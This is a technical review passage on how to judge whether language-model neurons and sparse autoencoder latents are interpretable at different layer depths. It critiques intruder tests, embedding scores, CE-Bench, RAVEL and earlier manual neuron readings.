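The marks also make the test easy for token-local units. A judge who sees "stop" marked four times doesn't need to notice "don't" or "won't", because the intruder will almost never have a mark on "stop". Like top-and-random sampling, the test therefore seldom shows whether the judge has understood the condition. It would probably also give high scores to latents in random networks, such as the one that responds to "vegetables".

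The number of latents counted as interpretable also depends on the criterion for passing. In Jedryszek and Crook's version for proteins, the 17 latents that passed had scores of at least 0.5. A weaker criterion, scoring significantly above chance, would have passed 61 of the 141. The number of trials per latent ranged from 24 to 54, depending on how much of its activation range had examples. To score significantly above chance at the usual 5 percent level, a latent needs about 0.38 with 24 trials but only 0.31 with 54. If latents in one layer had fewer usable examples, fewer of them would pass this test even if they were equally easy to understand.

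A variation on the test shows whether a latent's meaning changes with its activation strength. All five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different part of its activation range. If strong and weak activations meant the same thing, the judge would pick out that passage about 20 percent of the time, by chance. When four passages were among the strongest and one was among the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51 percent of the time, so the meaning of many latents seems to change. Repeating this at several depths would show whether weak activations are less consistent in some layers.

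### Scores without a judge

Paulo and Belrose also replaced the judge with a version of the embedding score that compares passages with each other instead of with an explanation. A latent scores well if the vectors of its activating passages are closer to each other than to the vectors of inactive passages. Passages with the strongest activations were the easiest to tell from inactive ones. Most AUROCs for separating a latent's stronger activations from its weaker ones were close to 0.5, although they reached 0.64 to 0.70 for the strongest tenth. Paulo and Belrose think the main problem is that the vectors describe the whole passage and barely reflect which token is active.

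This method would give higher scores to units that respond to topics, because medical passages, for example, resemble each other, while passages containing "stop" can be about anything. The scores could rise with depth because later layers contain more topic units, even if units that respond to the word "stop" are easier to explain.

*CE-Bench* uses no judge either, although GPT-4.1 wrote its test texts, which are 5,000 pairs of short stories on 1,000 subjects. In each pair, one story describes the subject in an extreme form and the other describes its opposite. For "computer", the first story is about a machine that maps the world's weather and cracks codes, and the second is about a "Null Device" that can't add two numbers.

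The benchmark averages each latent's activation over all the tokens of a story. If V₁ and V₂ are the lists of averages for the two stories, it calculates

C = |V₁ − V₂|

D = |(V₁ + V₂) − M|

score = max(C) + max(D) − 0.25·S

where M is the mean of V₁ + V₂ over all pairs and S is the SAE's sparsity. C measures how differently a latent responds to the two stories, and D measures how unusual its response to the subject is. Only the latent with the largest value counts in each case.

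In Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs at layers 10 and 15 scored higher than those at layers 0, 5, 20 and 25. The explainer can't have caused this peak, but the story pairs or the formula could have. The stories in each pair differ in meaning, and no pair is designed to differ only in spelling, punctuation or grammar, which many early units respond to. But the opposite descriptions avoid the subject's name, so an early latent for the word "computer" could still respond differently to the two stories.

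However, averaging over the whole story puts such a latent at a disadvantage. In a story of 100 tokens, a latent active on one token with strength 20 has an average of 0.2, while a latent active on half the tokens with strength 2 has an average of 1. If neither is active in the other story, the contrast is five times larger for the second latent, although the first may be just as easy to explain. The formula therefore favours latents that stay active throughout a description, and these may be most common in the middle layers. Running the same calculation on pairs that differ only in spelling or verb tense would show whether the peak moves.

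Because the score is a maximum over about 16,000 latents in each SAE, a layer can score well if a few latents respond strongly, even if most are incomprehensible. The maximum may also depend on how large activations are in each layer. *CE-Bench* describes a step that rescales the values, but the scores in its worked example, 109 and 196, look like raw activations.

The score isn't completely independent of written explanations. The researchers chose the weight of 0.25 because it made the score agree best with SAEBench, an existing benchmark that uses explanations written by a language model, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The SAEs they describe for this comparison all come from layer 12, so the agreement doesn't confirm the peak in the middle layers.

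In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) used a different test, RAVEL, which edits one fact about something, such as the continent Japan is in, and checks what else changes. The isolation score is the probability that other facts, such as Japan's capital, stay the same. This score tended to be higher in later layers, especially for neurons. Ye and colleagues suggest that facts of this kind may not yet be well formed in early layers.

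Isolation measures whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged, so an edit that changes nothing would get a perfect score. At layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, edits to neurons scored 0.95 on isolation but changed the intended fact only about 1 percent of the time. High isolation in late layers is therefore weak evidence that the units there are easy to understand.

### Reading units layer by layer

Researchers compared units at different depths before automated explanations existed. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia. For each neuron, a graduate student read the 25 text beginnings that activated it most and looked for patterns shared by at least three of them. The student classified each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such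 as a common topic.

Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", while one in layer 16 responded to text about TV shows. A human reader could be biased towards seeing topics in some layers, so Geva and colleagues added a test that doesn't rely on human judgment. For 1,600 neurons, they removed the last token from the texts that activated each neuron most. This changed the activation less in upper layers, as we would expect if those neurons depended less on the exact last token.

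*Universal neurons in GPT2 language models* gives a more detailed picture. The researchers compared five versions of the same network that had started training from different random weights, and looked for neurons that activated on the same text in every version. Only 1 to 5 percent did. To classify them, the researchers used several hundred automatic labels, such as whether a token contains a digit or is a plural noun. For each label they calculated

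1 − [(1 − β)·Var(a | no) + β·Var(a | yes)] / Var(a)

where a is the activation and β is the share of tokens with the label. This is the share of the neuron's variance that the label accounts for, which for a yes-or-no label equals the square of the correlation. It is effectively a simulation score for an explanation taken from a fixed list.

| Kind of neuron | Where it is most common |
|---|---|
| responds to one particular word or part of a word | first two layers |
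| responds to position in the text | layers 0 to 2 |
| responds to the previous token | layers 4 to 6 |
| responds to grammar, such as negation or verb form | no particular part of the network |
| raises the probability of a related set of next tokens | increasingly from the midpoint on |
| lowers the probability of a related set of next tokens | the last layers |

The findings about next tokens are the most secure because they come from the weights of all neurons, not just the universal ones. They held in all five versions of GPT-2 medium and were largely the same in five Pythia models. No explainer, judge or choice of passages could have produced this difference between layers.

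The list of labels would still be a poor measure of explainability. The researchers acknowledge that topics and concepts are much harder to label automatically than words and grammar, and that their tests miss many interpretable neurons. If we averaged each layer's best label score, the result could fall with depth because the list has too few labels for neurons in later layers.

### Context-sensitive neurons in the first layer

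The first layer contains exceptions to the simple progression these readings suggest, from words in early layers to meanings in late ones. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. "Favour", "centre" and "London" anywhere in the preceding text raise its activation, while "color", "defense" and "Texas" lower it.

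Six of the layer's attention heads, which are separate parts of the attention step, average over a long stretch of text. Their combined effect on a neuron is roughly

context input ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ · c(xᵢ)

where wᵢ depends on how far back token xᵢ is, and c(xᵢ) is a fixed contribution from that token. The neuron thus receives a running tally of clues. Across 1,000 texts, the tally had a median correlation of 0.95 with the real input from these heads.

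The method found more than 100 such neurons, including ones for astronomy, religious writing and computer code. It identifies them from the network's weights, using a single sample text. The Commonwealth English neuron wasn't active on that sample, so its pattern can't come from the choice of text.

But the analysis doesn't establish how much these neurons depend on context overall. It puts the word "the" in the current position and measures only what the surrounding text adds, so a neuron could still depend heavily on the current token. The search also wasn't meant to estimate what share of the layer's neurons are context-sensitive.

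Neurons of this kind could score badly in a standard pipeline despite having a simple description. Many 32-token passages contain no word that separates British from American spelling, so an explainer might receive only unrelated text. This could cause some of the low scores in early layers, although nobody has shown that it explains the low first-layer scores in Gemma.

### Different kinds of unit, but not necessarily harder ones

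A change in what units respond to doesn't by itself make them harder to explain. "Text ending in 'substitutes'" describes a shallow pattern and "text about TV shows" a semantic one, but the two explanations are equally short. We need to know how well people can describe the units at each depth, and the readings offer much less evidence on that.

The closest measurement comes from Geva and colleagues, whose readers found at least one pattern for every neuron. The patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the texts, apparently across all layers, which is consistent with a modest trend but not with a collapse in the upper layers. However, the readers found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. If those patterns didn't overlap, each would cover only about five of the 25 texts, so an explanation that named just one would miss most of what activates the neuron.

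A later reading was much less favourable. A member of Ye and colleagues' team read the top ten texts for each of 50 neurons from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, without knowing what kind of unit each was, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons. The two studies used different networks and different standards. Geva and colleagues accepted a pattern that appeared in three of 25 texts, while Ye and colleagues' reader gave each neuron a single overall label.

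The same reader found no clear pattern in 35 of 50 SAE latents from that layer, almost the same number as for neurons, but the automated explanation scores were 0.78 for latents and 0.71 for neurons. With samples of 50, the human comparison could miss a difference of 10 or even 15 percentage points, so it doesn't prove that the gap in automated scores is an artifact. Ye and colleagues' reading covers only one layer, so it can't show whether units without a clear pattern become more common with depth. There is strong evidence for a real change in the kind of unit, but showing that later units are harder to explain would require one reader, or one intruder test, applied the same way at every depth.
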